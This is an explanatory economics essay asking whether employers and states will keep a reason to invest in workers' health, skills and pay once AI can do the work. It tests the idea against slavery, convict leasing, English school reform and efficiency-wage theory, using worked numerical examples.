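# Will employers still have a reason to keep people healthy, skilled and well paid once AI does the work?

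## The claim, and the terms it needs

Workers who eat enough, stay healthy and know the job usually get more done. An employer who cares only about output may therefore raise wages or pay for meals, doctors and training, and a state that depends on its people's taxes may pay for schools and hospitals. Workers then gain health and income as a by-product of someone else's interest in production.

Several writers have lately turned this old observation into a warning about artificial intelligence, among them Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, who presents it as an unlikely but very bad outcome, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The warning has three steps:

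1. Employers and states looked after workers partly because doing so raised output.
2. AI that does the work removes that reason.
3. Nothing else of equal strength takes its place, so human welfare falls.

Human welfare here means how well people's lives go, mainly their health, nutrition, skill, safety and income. It does not mean state benefits.

The strength of the argument depends on how much "partly" means. If the pursuit of output never did much for workers, AI cannot take much away by ending it, and the argument is weak even if its assumptions about the technology are right. The phrase "welfare falls" is also unclear, because AI might make food and medicine so cheap that people live better than they do now, even though no employer has any reason to care whether they do. People would then have lost a protection without (yet) having lost any welfare.

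### What a worker adds

Output is the quantity of goods or services that a firm or country produces. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else unchanged. Suppose four bakers make 400 loaves a day and five make 480. The fifth baker's marginal product is 80 loaves a day. If each loaf brings in £1 after the cost of flour and fuel, the owner gains by hiring that baker at any wage below £80 a day. If the wage is between £60 and £80, the owner won't hire a sixth baker who would add only 60 loaves. The economist Becker (1962) starts from the same rule in *Investment in Human Capital*, that a profit-seeking firm in a competitive market hires until the marginal product equals the wage.

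Human capital is the skill, knowledge and health that raise what a person can produce. Becker counts medical care and vitamins as investments in it, along with schooling and on-the-job training. As with other capital, money spent on it now brings income later, but workers take it with them when they leave an employer.

An employer buys effective labour, which is the number of workers times how much each one gets done. Ten hungry labourers who each shift 8 tonnes of gravel deliver 80 tonnes, and so do eight well-fed ones who each shift 10. An employer who wants 80 tonnes will therefore feed the labourers better only if the extra food costs less than hiring two more workers.

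A substitute is an input that can take another's place. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of translation software that stands in for human interpreters at public events.

 

Two inputs are perfect substitutes when one can replace the other at a fixed rate. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), once AI and people become perfect substitutes, each additional unit of AI displaces the same amount of labour, however much AI is already in use. If one unit does the work of three clerks, an employer will pay the three clerks no more in total than the price of that unit. If a clerk becomes more productive, the improvement is worth only the price of the AI it saves.

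### What the firm is after

A firm's profit is what it earns from sales minus what it pays for inputs. With $N$ workers, each costing a wage $w$ and further spending $s$, and with machines costing $M$ in all:

$$\text{profit} = \text{sales} - (w + s)N - M$$

The formula has no term for workers' health or happiness. Both can still rise if improving them increases sales or lowers costs, but only to the extent that it does.

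In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) defended this on principle, arguing that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. Elrick and Thies quote the condition he had attached in 1962, that the firm stay "within the rules of the game", meaning open competition without deception or fraud. The argument about AI assumes only that firms mostly pursue profit, not that Friedman was right that they should. Some owners also care about their staff for reasons other than profit, and that care is one of the other motives that might or might not survive.

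People can also matter to profit as customers. Saint-Paul studies rich owners' political preferences under advanced automation and finds that those who sell luxuries favour policies that sustain a middle class, while those who sell necessities lean towards automation with minimal redistribution. So profit might give owners another reason to keep people well off when it no longer depends on their work, though apparently only some owners.

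States are harder to reduce to a formula, because rulers want revenue, soldiers, votes and public order in proportions that vary a good deal. To the extent that a state depends on taxes from people's work, it has much the same reason as an employer to keep those people productive.

### Two meanings of complementarity

Economists call two inputs complements when more of one makes the other more useful, as with lorries and drivers. In arguments about AI and welfare, the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

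Complementarity between welfare and output means that making workers better off raises what they produce. It doesn't require machines. For example, a landowner benefits from it when giving farmhands a proper midday meal leads them to hoe more rows in the afternoon.

*Endogenous Education and Factor Shares* defines capital–skill complementarity as the case in which more physical capital raises the marginal product of skills relative to that of raw labour. Galor and Moav (2006), in *Das Human-Kapital*, argue that industrial Europe came to work this way: as factory owners accumulated machinery, their profits depended more and more on educated workers, so they backed public schooling for "non-altruistic" reasons. Something similar can hold for health, since a tired worker can do more damage with a crane than with a spade.

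Let $Y$ be output, $K$ the stock of machinery and $s$ the spending on each worker. Welfare and output are complementary when a little more spending on each worker raises output, so $\partial Y/\partial s > 0$. Machines complement that spending when $\partial Y/\partial s$ grows as $K$ grows. A new machine can reduce the gain from spending on workers without eliminating it. For example, a till with a picture of each dish makes a cashier's arithmetic less valuable but still useful.

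AI could push in either direction. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* works through an office that produces reports from software $A$ and analysts' time $H$, which are strong complements:

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5/A + 0.5/H}$$

With 10 units each of analysts' time and software, output is 10. Doubling the software's efficiency raises output to about 13.33 and the marginal product of analysts' time from 0.5 to about 0.89, so the office has more reason to keep its analysts fit and well trained. If the two were perfect substitutes, with output equal to their average, output would rise to 15. An extra unit of analysts' time would still add 0.5, but the office could get the same gain by buying more software.

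Between these extremes, the result depends on how readily AI and people replace each other. In the baseline of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, they do so fairly readily: when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to AI, employers raise the ratio of AI to labour by about 2 per cent. More AI still raises the marginal product of labour in this case, because the growth in production outweighs the displacement. If the response were above roughly 3 per cent, more AI would lower the marginal product of labour. Nobody knows the right figure for future AI, and it may well differ between occupations.

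Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, likewise treat the direction as open. They distinguish five categories of technological change, including automating, expertise-levelling and task-creating technologies, and call a technology "pro-worker" only if it makes human skills more valuable.

"Complementarity" also has a looser, everyday meaning. Legge (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, uses "AI complementarity" for the idea that AI tools can and should enhance human capacity, and gives the example of customer-support agents who had an AI assistant. A tool can enhance workers' capacity and still weaken the employer's reason to spend on them. If an assistant lets a novice handle calls as well as a veteran, output per agent rises, but the employer gains less from training agents.

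### How much an employer will spend

An employer that maximises profit spends on a worker until the last pound spent brings back one pound of captured gain, meaning gain that goes to the employer rather than to the worker or a later employer. The money may go on a clinic, a training course, or higher wages where these reduce the cost of each unit of work (the theory of efficiency wages).

Under Becker's condition, a firm pays for training when the return, discounted because money next year is worth less than money now, at least covers the cost. Say a course costs £1,000 and afterwards the worker produces £600 a year more than the wage. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, two years of that return are worth £1,041 today, so the firm pays for the course. If the return lasts only one year, it is worth £545 and the firm does not pay. The calculation is the same whether the worker quits after the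 first year or a machine takes the job.

The rule gives people much protection only if four conditions hold: the spending works, the payer receives the gain, the worker is costly to replace, and the work still has to be done by people. Invented figures for a warehouse that pays for meals, a nurse and safety training show how three of these conditions affect the result.

| Yearly spending on each packer | Value of the extra work | Employer's share if half the gain leaks away | Value of the extra work if a machine can do it at a fifth of the cost |
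|---|---|---|---|
| First £100 | £400 | £200 | £80 |
| Second £100 | £240 | £120 | £48 |
| Third £100 | £120 | £60 | £24 |
| Fourth £100 | £60 | £30 | £12 |

An employer who keeps the whole gain spends £300 on each packer. A fourth £100 might spare a packer years of back pain, but it would bring in only £60 of work, so the employer doesn't spend it. Even when every condition holds, the rule protects health only while the extra work brings in at least as much as the employer spends to get it.

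If half the gain goes to others, spending falls to £200. Becker shows that a firm captures a return on training only if the worker's marginal product rises by more than the wage. When other firms value the new skill just as much, competition pushes the wage up by the full amount. Galor and Moav quote James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, who told a parliamentary committee in 1867–68 that manufacturers who founded schools would do it "in order that others may reap the benefit". A state is better placed to capture a return, since it can tax the worker at whichever firm employs them. If it takes 30 per cent of earnings, a school place that adds £50,000 to a pupil's lifetime pay returns £15,000 in tax.

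Replacement cost is what an employer spends to replace a lost worker with another worker or a machine. Suppose £100 of care cuts a packer's yearly chance of leaving through illness or injury by five percentage points. If a replacement costs £4,000 to find and train, the care saves £200 a year on average. If other workers are ready to start and a replacement costs £500, it saves £25, less than the care costs. Replacement cost matters most for spending that takes a long time to have an effect, such as treatment or schooling. A meal that pays for itself by evening is worth buying even for a worker who may leave next week, unless the employer can replace them with someone who has already eaten.

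In the table's last column, the employer spends nothing. The meals and the nurse work as well as before, and the employer would capture all of the gain, but a machine now supplies for £80 the extra work that used to be worth £400. AI changes how much that extra work is worth and how cheaply an employer can do without the person, but not how food affects the body.

### Spending per worker and the number employed

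How much an employer spends on each worker is separate from how many workers it employs. A firm with 100 workers might spend £500 a year on the health and training of each. If it automates and keeps 20 people to run costly machines, it might spend £3,000 a year on each of them because their mistakes are now expensive. Spending per worker would rise sixfold and total spending would rise from £50,000 to £60,000, but the other 80 people would lose everything the firm used to provide. A survey of the remaining staff would show that they are better looked after, but it would leave out the 80 people who lost their jobs.

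The opposite can happen too. A tool that makes a job easy to learn may lead a firm to hire more people and train each of them less.

Becker's account of layoffs shows why past spending on training gives workers only limited protection. A firm that has paid to train someone in its own methods will keep that worker through a temporary slump, because it would lose its investment if the worker found another job. If the worker's marginal product falls permanently below the wage, the firm lets the worker go, however much it spent on the training.

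### People the rule never covered

The rule gives an employer no reason to spend on someone who does no work and never will. That excludes people too disabled or ill to work, most old people, and unemployed people whom no employer expects to need. The boundary is unclear, because children count as future workers, and a state may keep unemployed people healthy and trained if it expects to want their labour again.

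Becker explains many company pensions in the same way, even though they pay people who no longer work. A plan that penalises workers who quit before retirement helps the firm keep people it has paid to train, and he suggests that this may have been a major reason such plans spread. The pensioner is then paid under a promise the firm made while it still wanted the work. Someone who has never been able to work has no such promise, and depends on family, charity, or a state acting from some motive other than output.

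## Before 1914: replaceable workers on plantations, schooled workers in factories

British planters in the Caribbean needed enslaved Africans to plant, cut and mill their sugar, and people who were ill or starving could do less work. The planters still worked great numbers of them to death. In *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808*, Sheridan (1983) used import records and population counts to calculate how fast Jamaica's enslaved population would have shrunk without new arrivals. The yearly rate fell over the eighteenth century, from 3.6 per cent in its first 25 years to 3.5 per cent in the next 25, then to 2.7 per cent and finally to 2.0 per cent. Sheridan calls this a mortality rate, but it is deaths minus births, so the share of people who died each year was higher.

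Over the century Jamaica's planters brought in about 575,000 Africans, but the enslaved population grew by only about 250,000. New arrivals were in the most danger, and one in three died within three years, according to Discovering Bristol's page *The plantation economy*. Sheridan blames overwork, hunger, disease, accidents and brutal punishment.

### Buying against rearing

Planters generally thought it cheaper to buy an adult than to raise a child to working age. Sheridan (1985) writes in *Doctors and Slaves* that the low price of new captives was probably the main reason deaths exceeded births. The following example uses invented prices to show how the calculation might have come out.

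Suppose an African worker costs £40. If one in three newcomers dies within three years, the planter has to buy three to have two left, at a cost of £60 per survivor. A child born on the estate costs £4 a year to keep for 14 years, or £56, and the mother misses £6 of field work around the birth. If, for every child who lives, another dies at age two after costing the estate £14, a worker reared on the estate costs £76.

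| | New captive costs £40 | New captive costs £80 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying one worker who survives | £60 | £120 |
| Rearing one worker | £76 | £76 |
| Yearly saving from £3 of extra food that cuts the risk of death by four percentage points | £2.40 | £4.80 |

At the lower price the planter buys adults, and doesn't give them the extra food either, because £3 of food saves only £2.40. At the higher price both choices reverse. (The figures leave out interest, which makes rearing dearer, and the work that newcomers did before they died, which makes buying cheaper.)

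Buying also affected who lived on the estates. Planters preferred young men because pregnancy and child care took women out of the fields. African traders also offered fewer women for sale. In 121 cargoes landed in Jamaica between 1764 and 1784, 62 per cent of the people were male. Fewer women meant fewer births, so planters had to buy more people.

If planters treated slaves according to what a replacement cost, they should have treated them better when replacements were scarce. Sheridan thinks they did in the first decades of Caribbean sugar, from about 1640, when slaves were few and each was a large investment. Richard Ligon, who lived in Barbados from 1647 to 1650, wrote that planters bought as many women as men and fed them well. But this evidence is weak, because Ligon may flatter the planters and conditions may have worsened later for another reason. As cane took over land that had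 fed livestock, planters relied on people with hoes instead of animals with ploughs, and made them carry baskets of dung to the fields.

North America is a bigger problem for the explanation. The United States received about 6 per cent of the Africans brought to the New World, but by 1825 it had about a quarter of the New World's enslaved people. The British West Indies received 17 per cent of the Africans and had about 10 per cent of the enslaved people. *A Tale of Two Plantations* estimates that twelve or thirteen Africans were landed in the Caribbean for every one in North America. Births had exceeded deaths among enslaved people on the southern mainland since the early eighteenth century, when planters there could still buy from the same Atlantic trade. So cheap replacement can't by itself explain the Caribbean death toll. Sugar probably accounts for much of the difference, because it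 demanded longer and harder work than cotton, coffee or tobacco.

### After the trade closed

Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, so planters could no longer buy people from Africa to replace enslaved workers who died. The cost of replacing a worker rose steeply. An owner who still wanted to be producing sugar in twenty years now had to keep enslaved people alive and see that they had children.

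Some reform began before the ban, during what Sheridan describes as a period of "amelioration" from the late eighteenth century. Critics outside the islands pressed planters to encourage family life and births, and estates built more hospitals, with more beds and better equipment. But John Tharp staffed medical care on his Jamaican properties mostly with people who were of little use in the fields. In an inventory from April 1805, 44 of the 51 attendants were themselves weak, diseased or worn out, and only one of the seven midwives was healthy. The attendants' average value in the inventory was £68, compared with £98 for all 2,990 people Tharp owned.

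Sheridan finds little sign that the attendants got better at their work as the hospitals grew. A doctor named Williamson complained about the midwives' methods. He proposed that the government of Jamaica set up two or three maternity hospitals, where a trained man would teach women from the estates, but the government did nothing.

Births improved somewhat. Morgan (2006), in *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834*, reports that about half of enslaved women in the British Caribbean were childless in the mid-eighteenth century and as many as a third at emancipation. In the United States the figure was 10 per cent. Morgan attributes this childlessness to poor food, the harsh routine of cane work, disease and whatever reasons the women had for avoiding pregnancy. Barbados was the only British Caribbean island where births came to exceed deaths after 1807.

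The failure is worse than it looks because newcomers had died at the highest rate, so deaths should have fallen once they stopped arriving, even if planters changed nothing. The long improvement in Jamaica, from 3.6 to 2.0 per cent a year, came before the ban, partly because more of the population was island-born and more of it was female. That leaves rather little to credit to the higher cost of replacing workers.

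One likely reason is timing. A planter who spared a pregnant woman from the cane fields lost sugar that year and gained a worker a decade or more later. A gain that distant was worth little to him, and fear of abolition made it worth even less. A child born in 1820 turned 14 in 1834, when Britain's abolition of slavery took effect. But Barbados had the same law and crop, so timing can't explain everything.

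### Convict leasing in the American South

A slave owner who let someone die lost at least the price of another slave. After the American Civil War, mine owners, railway builders and planters in the South could lease prisoners, whose deaths cost them less. The Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery except as punishment for a crime, and every former Confederate state but Virginia leased prisoners to private employers. In a review of *One Dies, Get Another*, the historian Matthew Mancini's book on the system from 1866 to 1928, the economist Brinkley (1999) explains that when an employer can replace a worker for nothing, money spent on upkeep only reduces profit. If a prisoner fell ill and died, a lessee who could get another from the state for nothing lost only the days of work missed during the illness.

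In Alabama, a quarter of Black leased convicts died in 1873. Brinkley puts the death rate of leased convicts at about ten times that of prisoners in states that did not lease. Caribbean planters lost one in three enslaved newcomers over three years, or about 13 per cent a year, which is half of Alabama's rate. The enslaved population of the American South had grown by births, which would have been impossible if a quarter of it had died every year.

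These comparisons are rough. The year 1873 may have been unusually bad, and an enslaved population included children and house servants, who did not do the heaviest work. Prisoners elsewhere are a closer match for leased convicts, but many presumably lived in a different climate and did different work.

Leased prisoners suffered from racism and torture as well as from being cheap to replace. In Texas, where about half the inmates were Black, the authorities sent Black prisoners to the sugar plantations and white and Latino prisoners to less dangerous work. A lessee could replace a white prisoner as cheaply as a Black one, so the difference in treatment must have come from racism. Racism also helped to supply the prisoners. A Louisiana court convicted 38 members of a Black social club in a mock trial and sent them to forced labour. In Arkansas, where no state official had the power to check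 on leased prisoners, the abuse went well beyond saving money on food. Mines and plantations there commonly had secret graveyards for men whom guards had beaten or tortured to death.

State governments also profited from convict leasing, which brought in 10 per cent of Alabama's revenue in 1883 and 73 per cent in 1898. A government that relied on this income gained from convicting more people, and the income depended very little on whether they survived.

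Convict leasing also hurt free workers, because mine owners could replace them with leased convicts. In Tennessee, miners' pay fell from $1.25 to $0.50 per ton of coal wherever mines brought in convicts, and the state's largest coal company admitted that it used convicts mainly to break strikes and keep unions out.

In every state, newspapers exposed the abuse within two years of the start of leasing and generally again at each election, but leasing continued. Brinkley argues that it ended when political reform opened the contracts to real bidding and a convict came to cost about as much as a free worker. Lessees responded to the higher price by giving up their convicts rather than looking after them better, and the states put the convicts on chain gangs, where they were little better off.

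### English industry with and without schools

English factory owners hired free workers who could leave, but for several decades they had little use for educated ones. In 1841 only 4.9 per cent of male workers and 2.2 per cent of female workers held jobs that strictly required literacy, a figure Galor and Moav take from the historian David Mitch. Investment rose from 6 to 11.7 per cent of national income between 1760 and 1831, without a matching rise in skilled labour. Workers learned on the job. Many were children, and employers would lose their work if they went to school. The state spent almost nothing on teaching people to read. Alexander Galloway, a master engineer, was an exception. He ran his works from drawings and written instructions, and said in 1824 that he turned away men who could not read and write.

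By the 1860s more employers thought like Galloway. Britain had won most of the prizes at the 1851 exhibition, but at the Paris Exhibition of 1867 it led in only 10 of 90 classes of manufactures. One juror blamed the lack of industrial education. Manufacturers said they needed universal schooling to find workers who would make good foremen. W. E. Forster, the minister responsible for education, told the Commons that industrial prosperity depended on providing elementary schools quickly. The Education Act of 1870 made the state responsible for seeing that every child could attend one. The share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11 per cent in 1855 to 25 per cent in 1870 and 74 per cent in 1900.

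Forster was trying to win support for schools, so his speech is better evidence of which arguments worked in Parliament than of why people wanted the schools. Galor and Moav offer a model and a test of the economic motive.

### When owners gain from a school tax

In the model, firms make output $Y$ from physical capital $K$ (machinery) and human capital $H$:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} H^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology and $\alpha$ is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. Workers start with no wealth. They earn too little to leave their children anything, and nobody will lend to a child against future wages, so without public schools each child grows up with only basic skills, which count as 1. Owners pass on wealth $B$ to the next generation. A tax takes a fraction $\tau$ of it for schools, and the rest becomes machinery:

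$$K = (1-\tau)B, \qquad H = h(\tau B)$$

The function $h$ gives the human capital that results from school spending. It rises more and more slowly, since the tenth year of lessons adds less than the first. A pound that goes to a school can't buy a machine, so the owners gain from the tax only if the pound adds more to output in the classroom than in the factory. This happens once the ratio of physical to human capital passes

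$$\tilde{k} = \frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the human capital gained from the first unit of schooling. Below that level the best school tax for everyone, workers included, is zero.

For example, if $A = 10$, $\alpha = 1/2$, and human capital is $\sqrt{1+e}$, where $e$ is school spending, then $\gamma = 1/2$ and the threshold is 2.

| Inherited wealth | Spent on schools | Machinery | Human capital | Output | Owners' half |
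|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 28.3 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 1.73 | 32.2 | 16.1 |

Owners with wealth of 1 lose by paying for schools, but owners with wealth of 8 can spend a quarter of it on schooling other people's children and end up with 16.1 instead of 14.1. Workers' wages rise by the same amount. The owners do best by spreading the money widely, because spending two units on one child and none on another produces a total of 2.73 units of human capital, while spending one unit on each produces 2.83.

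A single firm would still not pay for schooling. Suppose 100 equal owners hold the wealth of 8 between them, and one of them alone pays a hundredth of the school bill, 0.02. That owner gives up about 0.035 of income from machinery. The slightly better-educated workforce raises all owners' income by about 0.07, but the owner who paid gets only a hundredth of that, 0.0007. Kitson, the Leeds ironmaster, had made this complaint to Parliament in the 1860s. The Factory Acts of 1802 and 1833 had required some manufacturers to run schools for the children they employed, but few did. (Firms do pay for some kinds of training, for reasons that economists worked out much later.) American employers had the same problem at the county level. Counties funded their own schools, but workers moved, so employers who backed school spending in one county could be paying to educate the next county's workforce.

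In Galor and Moav's model, owners and workers agree on the school tax because each side's share of output is assumed never to change. Galor and Moav point out that if physical and human capital were easier to substitute for each other than this assumption implies, the poor would want a higher school tax than the rich. The model also leaves out movements of workers and capital between countries. British investors sent a great deal of capital abroad in the nineteenth century, and Galor and Moav concede that this could have reduced the need to educate workers at home. Owners who can build mills in other countries have less reason to pay for schools in their own.

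### The vote of 1902

The Education Act of 1902, or Balfour Act, created state secondary schools in England. It was the first education act with a surviving record of how each MP voted at the final stage, because MPs had passed the earlier ones by voice vote. Of the 562 MPs, 221 voted for it, 115 voted against and 226 abstained. If industrialists wanted schools because they needed skilled workers, MPs from counties with more skilled industry should have been more likely to vote for the act.

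Galor and Moav tested this on 455 Liberal and Conservative MPs with an ordered probit, a method for ordered outcomes (here no, abstain and yes). The sign and precision of its coefficients are informative, but their size is hard to interpret directly. With only county income held constant, the coefficient on skill-intensive employment was 5.73, about four and a half times its standard error. It fell to 4.18 when they allowed for the share of Protestants outside the Church of England, who disliked the Act because it gave the Church a role in running schools. When they added the MP's party, it fell to 2.62, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

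Party matters so much because MPs voted largely along party lines. Conservatives split 155 to 3 in favour and Liberals 98 to 19 against, not counting abstentions. Galor and Moav reply that skilled industry also influenced which party won the seat, since each extra percentage point of employment in skilled industry made an MP about 1.7 percentage points less likely to be a Liberal. That is possible, but voters chose parties for many reasons, including religion, so the party effect may have little to do with skill.

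The measure of skilled industry is also broad. It combines engineering with shops, banking, insurance and the professions, and its source data set labels the whole group "Middle Class". Perhaps MPs were pleasing clerks and shopkeepers who wanted secondary schools for their own children. Galor and Moav did check whether MPs from such counties voted alike on everything, and found no link between the measure and a vote on an income tax bill in the same year. So the pattern does have something to do with schools, but the test can't separate employers' demand for skilled workers from parents' demand for schooling.

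### Landowners who wanted fewer schools

Schools that benefit factory owners may hurt landowners. Literacy doesn't make farmhands hoe faster, but it lets them leave for jobs in town, which raises farm wages and lowers land rents. Frederick II of Prussia worried in 1779 that country people who learned too much would go off to the cities and become secretaries. Galor, Moav and Vollrath (2008), in *Inequality in Land Ownership, the Emergence of Human Capital Promoting Institutions*, model an economy where landowners can block school spending. Landowners stop blocking it once they own enough industrial capital to share in the gains from schooling, and the more concentrated land ownership is, the more capital that takes.

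They tested the idea on American states during the spread of high schools. In 1900 Alabama spent $3.16 per child on schools and Massachusetts spent $44.57 (in 1920 dollars). For each state, they counted how many of the largest farms together held a fifth of the farmland in 1880, then measured the share held by that same number of farms in 1900 and 1920. They compared changes in this share with changes in school spending per child about twenty years later. Comparing changes removes the effect of any state characteristic that stayed the same, which includes religious make-up if it did not change. They had 79 observations from 41 states and controlled for changes in income, in the Black share of the population and, in the fuller versions, in the urban share.

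A fall of ten percentage points in large farms' share of the land was associated with 21 to 27 per cent more spending per child in the next period. Galor and colleagues calculate that Vermont would have spent about 25 per cent more per child if large farms had held as small a share of its land as of California's. That would have closed over a third of the gap between the two states in 1940, when California spent $68 per child and Vermont $41. When they allowed each state its own trend, the estimate grew but became much less precise, and was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

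Something else might have both broken up large farms and raised school spending, so the researchers looked for an outside cause of the change in landholding. Cotton favoured large holdings, and its price fell relative to that of corn throughout the period. Large farms should therefore have declined most in states whose climate suited cotton, whatever people there thought about schools. Using only the changes in landholding that climate and prices predict, the researchers found an effect on school spending about a third larger than in the matching estimate that used all the changes.

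This is better evidence than the 1902 vote, but it has two weaknesses. The landholding figures come from census counts of farms by size, so a plantation that one family owned but rented out to twenty sharecroppers could be counted as twenty small farms. Cheaper cotton may also have made children's field work less valuable, which could have raised school attendance and spending without any change in what landowners wanted.

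Race had a separate effect on school spending, which grew more slowly where the Black share of the population rose. Southern states gave Black schools very little money or shut Black children out altogether. According to one historian whom Galor and colleagues cite, Southern governments also held back on education because educated workers might leave and the North would then benefit. As with Kitson, the objection was that somebody else would gain.

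Galor and colleagues add cases where land reform and schooling came together. In Japan, the government began giving farmers title to land in the 1870s, and school attendance among school-age children rose from 28 per cent in 1873 to 94 per cent in 1903. They accept another possible explanation for such cases, that the landed class lost power for other reasons and both reforms followed. Land reform also didn't always come first. South Korea passed its education law in 1949, a year before it began to redistribute land, though its constitution had already promised the reform.

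### Other reasons for mass schooling

Much of Europe built schools before its industry needed them. Prussia made education compulsory for children aged 5 to 13 in the eighteenth century, though it enforced the rule poorly, and France, Sweden and the Netherlands also started before they industrialised. Galor and Moav acknowledge that religion, military efficiency and the wish to hold a nation together drove these early systems. In the United States, 89 per cent of white people could already read in 1870, before industry's demand for schooling took off. The demand for skilled labour can at most explain the later expansion of schooling and its turn towards science and technical subjects. Even that is uncertain, because the extra pay that English workers earned for skill stayed fairly flat, and it should have risen if employers were competing for scarce skill. Galor and Moav answer that the new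 schools increased the supply of skilled workers as fast as industry increased the demand, which fits the facts but is hard to check.

Workers' votes are another possible explanation for the spread of schooling, but much of it came before workers were a majority of voters. Working-class voters did not become a majority in all of England's urban counties until 1884. By then more than half of children aged 5 to 14 were in primary school, five times the proportion of three decades earlier. In France the share had also passed half before the revolution of 1848 brought in nearly universal male suffrage. Autocratic states expanded schooling too. Still, workers could have had influence without a majority. The Reform Act of 1867 nearly doubled Britain's electorate three years before the Education Act of 1870, and nearly all elementary schools dropped their fees only in 1891, when working men did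 have a majority.

Elites' fear of revolt is the hardest explanation to rule out. Some economists see reform in this period as a concession the rich made to avoid losing everything, and others describe schools as a way to keep the poor orderly. If either is right, schooling should come before workers have power, as it did, so the dates that count against the voting explanation don't count against these. The 1902 test includes one partial check. If MPs wanted schools to control crime and disorder, those from more urban counties should have been keener on the Act, and they were not. This check is weak because 1902 was long after the unrest of the 1830s and 1840s, and because an MP for an engineering district who feared revolt would have voted the same way as one who wanted better foremen.

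## From 1957: the theory that better-fed workers cost less, and its tests

Unlike a planter, who decided how much enslaved workers ate, an employer of free labourers decides only what to pay them. But very poor people spend most of their pay on food, so a low wage can leave them too weak to work well. In 1957 the economist Harvey Leibenstein argued that at very low wages each person does so little that labour runs short even in a crowded country, while at higher wages each does so much more that some workers are no longer needed. James Mirrlees and Joseph Stiglitz developed the theory in the 1970s. In *Productivity, Wages and Nutrition* (1978), Bliss and Stern worked through its logic and compared it with the evidence on food, work and wages, mostly from India.

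The theory was meant to explain why employers in poor countries didn't cut pay, even though many people had no work and would have accepted less than the going wage. One possible reason is that a pay cut can make labour more expensive. As Ayalew (2003) notes, economists later extended the idea to rich countries, where the link between pay and work need not involve food.

### What the body takes first

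A person who lies still all day burns energy to breathe, keep warm and maintain tissue, and food has to cover this before any is left for work. In the 1970s most researchers relied on estimates from a joint committee of the UN's food and health agencies. The committee put the daily needs of a moderately active man of 65 kg at 3,000 Calories. Keeping a resting body alive took 1,700 of these, and eating, digesting, washing and other minor activities took another 900, which left 400 for work. On these figures, a man who eats 2,600 Calories can't work without losing weight, and one who eats 3,400 instead of 3,000 gets 13 per cent more food but has twice as much energy for work.

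Dasgupta (2015), in *Malnutrition and Poverty Traps*, likens the food a body needs to maintain itself to a fixed cost, such as the rent a baker owes before selling any bread. A graph of daily work against food therefore stays at zero until the food meets those needs. It then climbs steeply, and levels off at high intakes because muscles tire however much a person eats.

Experiments and wartime records support the steep part of the curve. In the 1940s the physiologist Ancel Keys and colleagues fed 32 American volunteers 1,600 Calories a day for 24 weeks. In figures from this experiment that Bliss and Stern reproduce in the second part of their study, losing a tenth of body weight went with a 20 per cent fall in the work people did, and losing a fifth went with an 80 per cent fall. The capacity for prolonged work fell by only 10 and 50 per cent respectively, so hungry people were also saving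 energy by doing less than they could.

In German steelworks, the food energy left for work after meeting basic needs fell by 39 per cent between 1939 and 1944, and output per man fell by 36 per cent. Food can't have been the only cause, since rations rose slightly in the last of those years while output kept falling. Ruhr coal miners dug about 40 per cent more coal when they had 1,600 Calories for work than when they had 1,200, but they lost 1.2 kg in six weeks, so part of the extra energy came from their own bodies.

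The exact position of the curve is hard to establish. To show how far experts could disagree, Bliss and Stern chose the lowest defensible figure at each step and brought the 3,000 Calories down to about 2,050, though they weren't recommending the lower figure. The whole reduction came from the estimate of the body's own needs. Depending on which estimate is used, a man who eats 2,500 Calories has 850 to spare for work or is 100 short of what he needs to get through an idle day.

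Some researchers also doubted that low food intake does much harm. P. V. Sukhatme, an Indian statistician, claimed that over a wide range of intakes the body adjusts to less food by using energy more efficiently, with no loss of weight or ability. If so, an employer could pay less and get the same work. Dasgupta and Ray (1986), in *Adapting to Undernourishment*, found no statistical evidence of such long-term adaptation. Clinical studies suggested that people could adapt to some extent, but with more illness and less capacity for sustained physical and mental activity.

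### The cheapest wage

Let $w$ be the daily wage and $e(w)$ the work that a labourer on that wage delivers in a day. An employer who wants a given amount of work for the least money makes the unit cost of effective labour, $w/e(w)$, as low as possible. At the lowest point a small change in the wage leaves the unit cost unchanged:

$$\frac{d}{dw}\left(\frac{w}{e(w)}\right) = \frac{e(w) - w\,e'(w)}{e(w)^2} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{e'(w)\,w}{e(w)} = 1$$

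The wage that satisfies this condition is the efficiency wage, at which a raise of 1 per cent brings 1 per cent more work. Below it, the same raise brings more than 1 per cent, so the employer saves money by paying more.

Suppose subsistence costs 4 a day and the work delivered at a daily wage of $w$ is $e(w) = \sqrt{w-4}$. The left side of the condition is then $w/(2(w-4))$, which equals 1 when the wage is 8.

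| Daily wage | Work delivered | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 2.45 | 4.08 |
| 12 | 2.83 | 4.24 |

An employer who needs 100 units of work can hire 50 labourers at a wage of 8, for a total of 400. At a wage of 6, the same work takes about 71 labourers and costs 424. So the employer pays 8 even if plenty of people would work for 6, and the labourers eat better than they would on the lowest wage they would accept. A wage of 10 would feed them better still, but it would raise the cost of each unit of work from 4 to 4.08, so the employer has no reason to pay it.

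If 80 people want these jobs, 30 go without. The employer turns them away even though they would gladly work for 6. To explain why they can't undercut the others, Bliss and Stern imagine that the employer pays by the task. Each labourer does two tasks a day for 8. Someone with no other food can't do two tasks a day on less than that, so a jobless person can't offer a lower price per task.

All this assumes that workers are plentiful. In Dasgupta's version of the model, if land and equipment are productive enough, employers want more labour than the whole workforce can supply at the efficiency wage. Everyone then has a job, and workers are well fed because employers competing for scarce labour push pay above 8.

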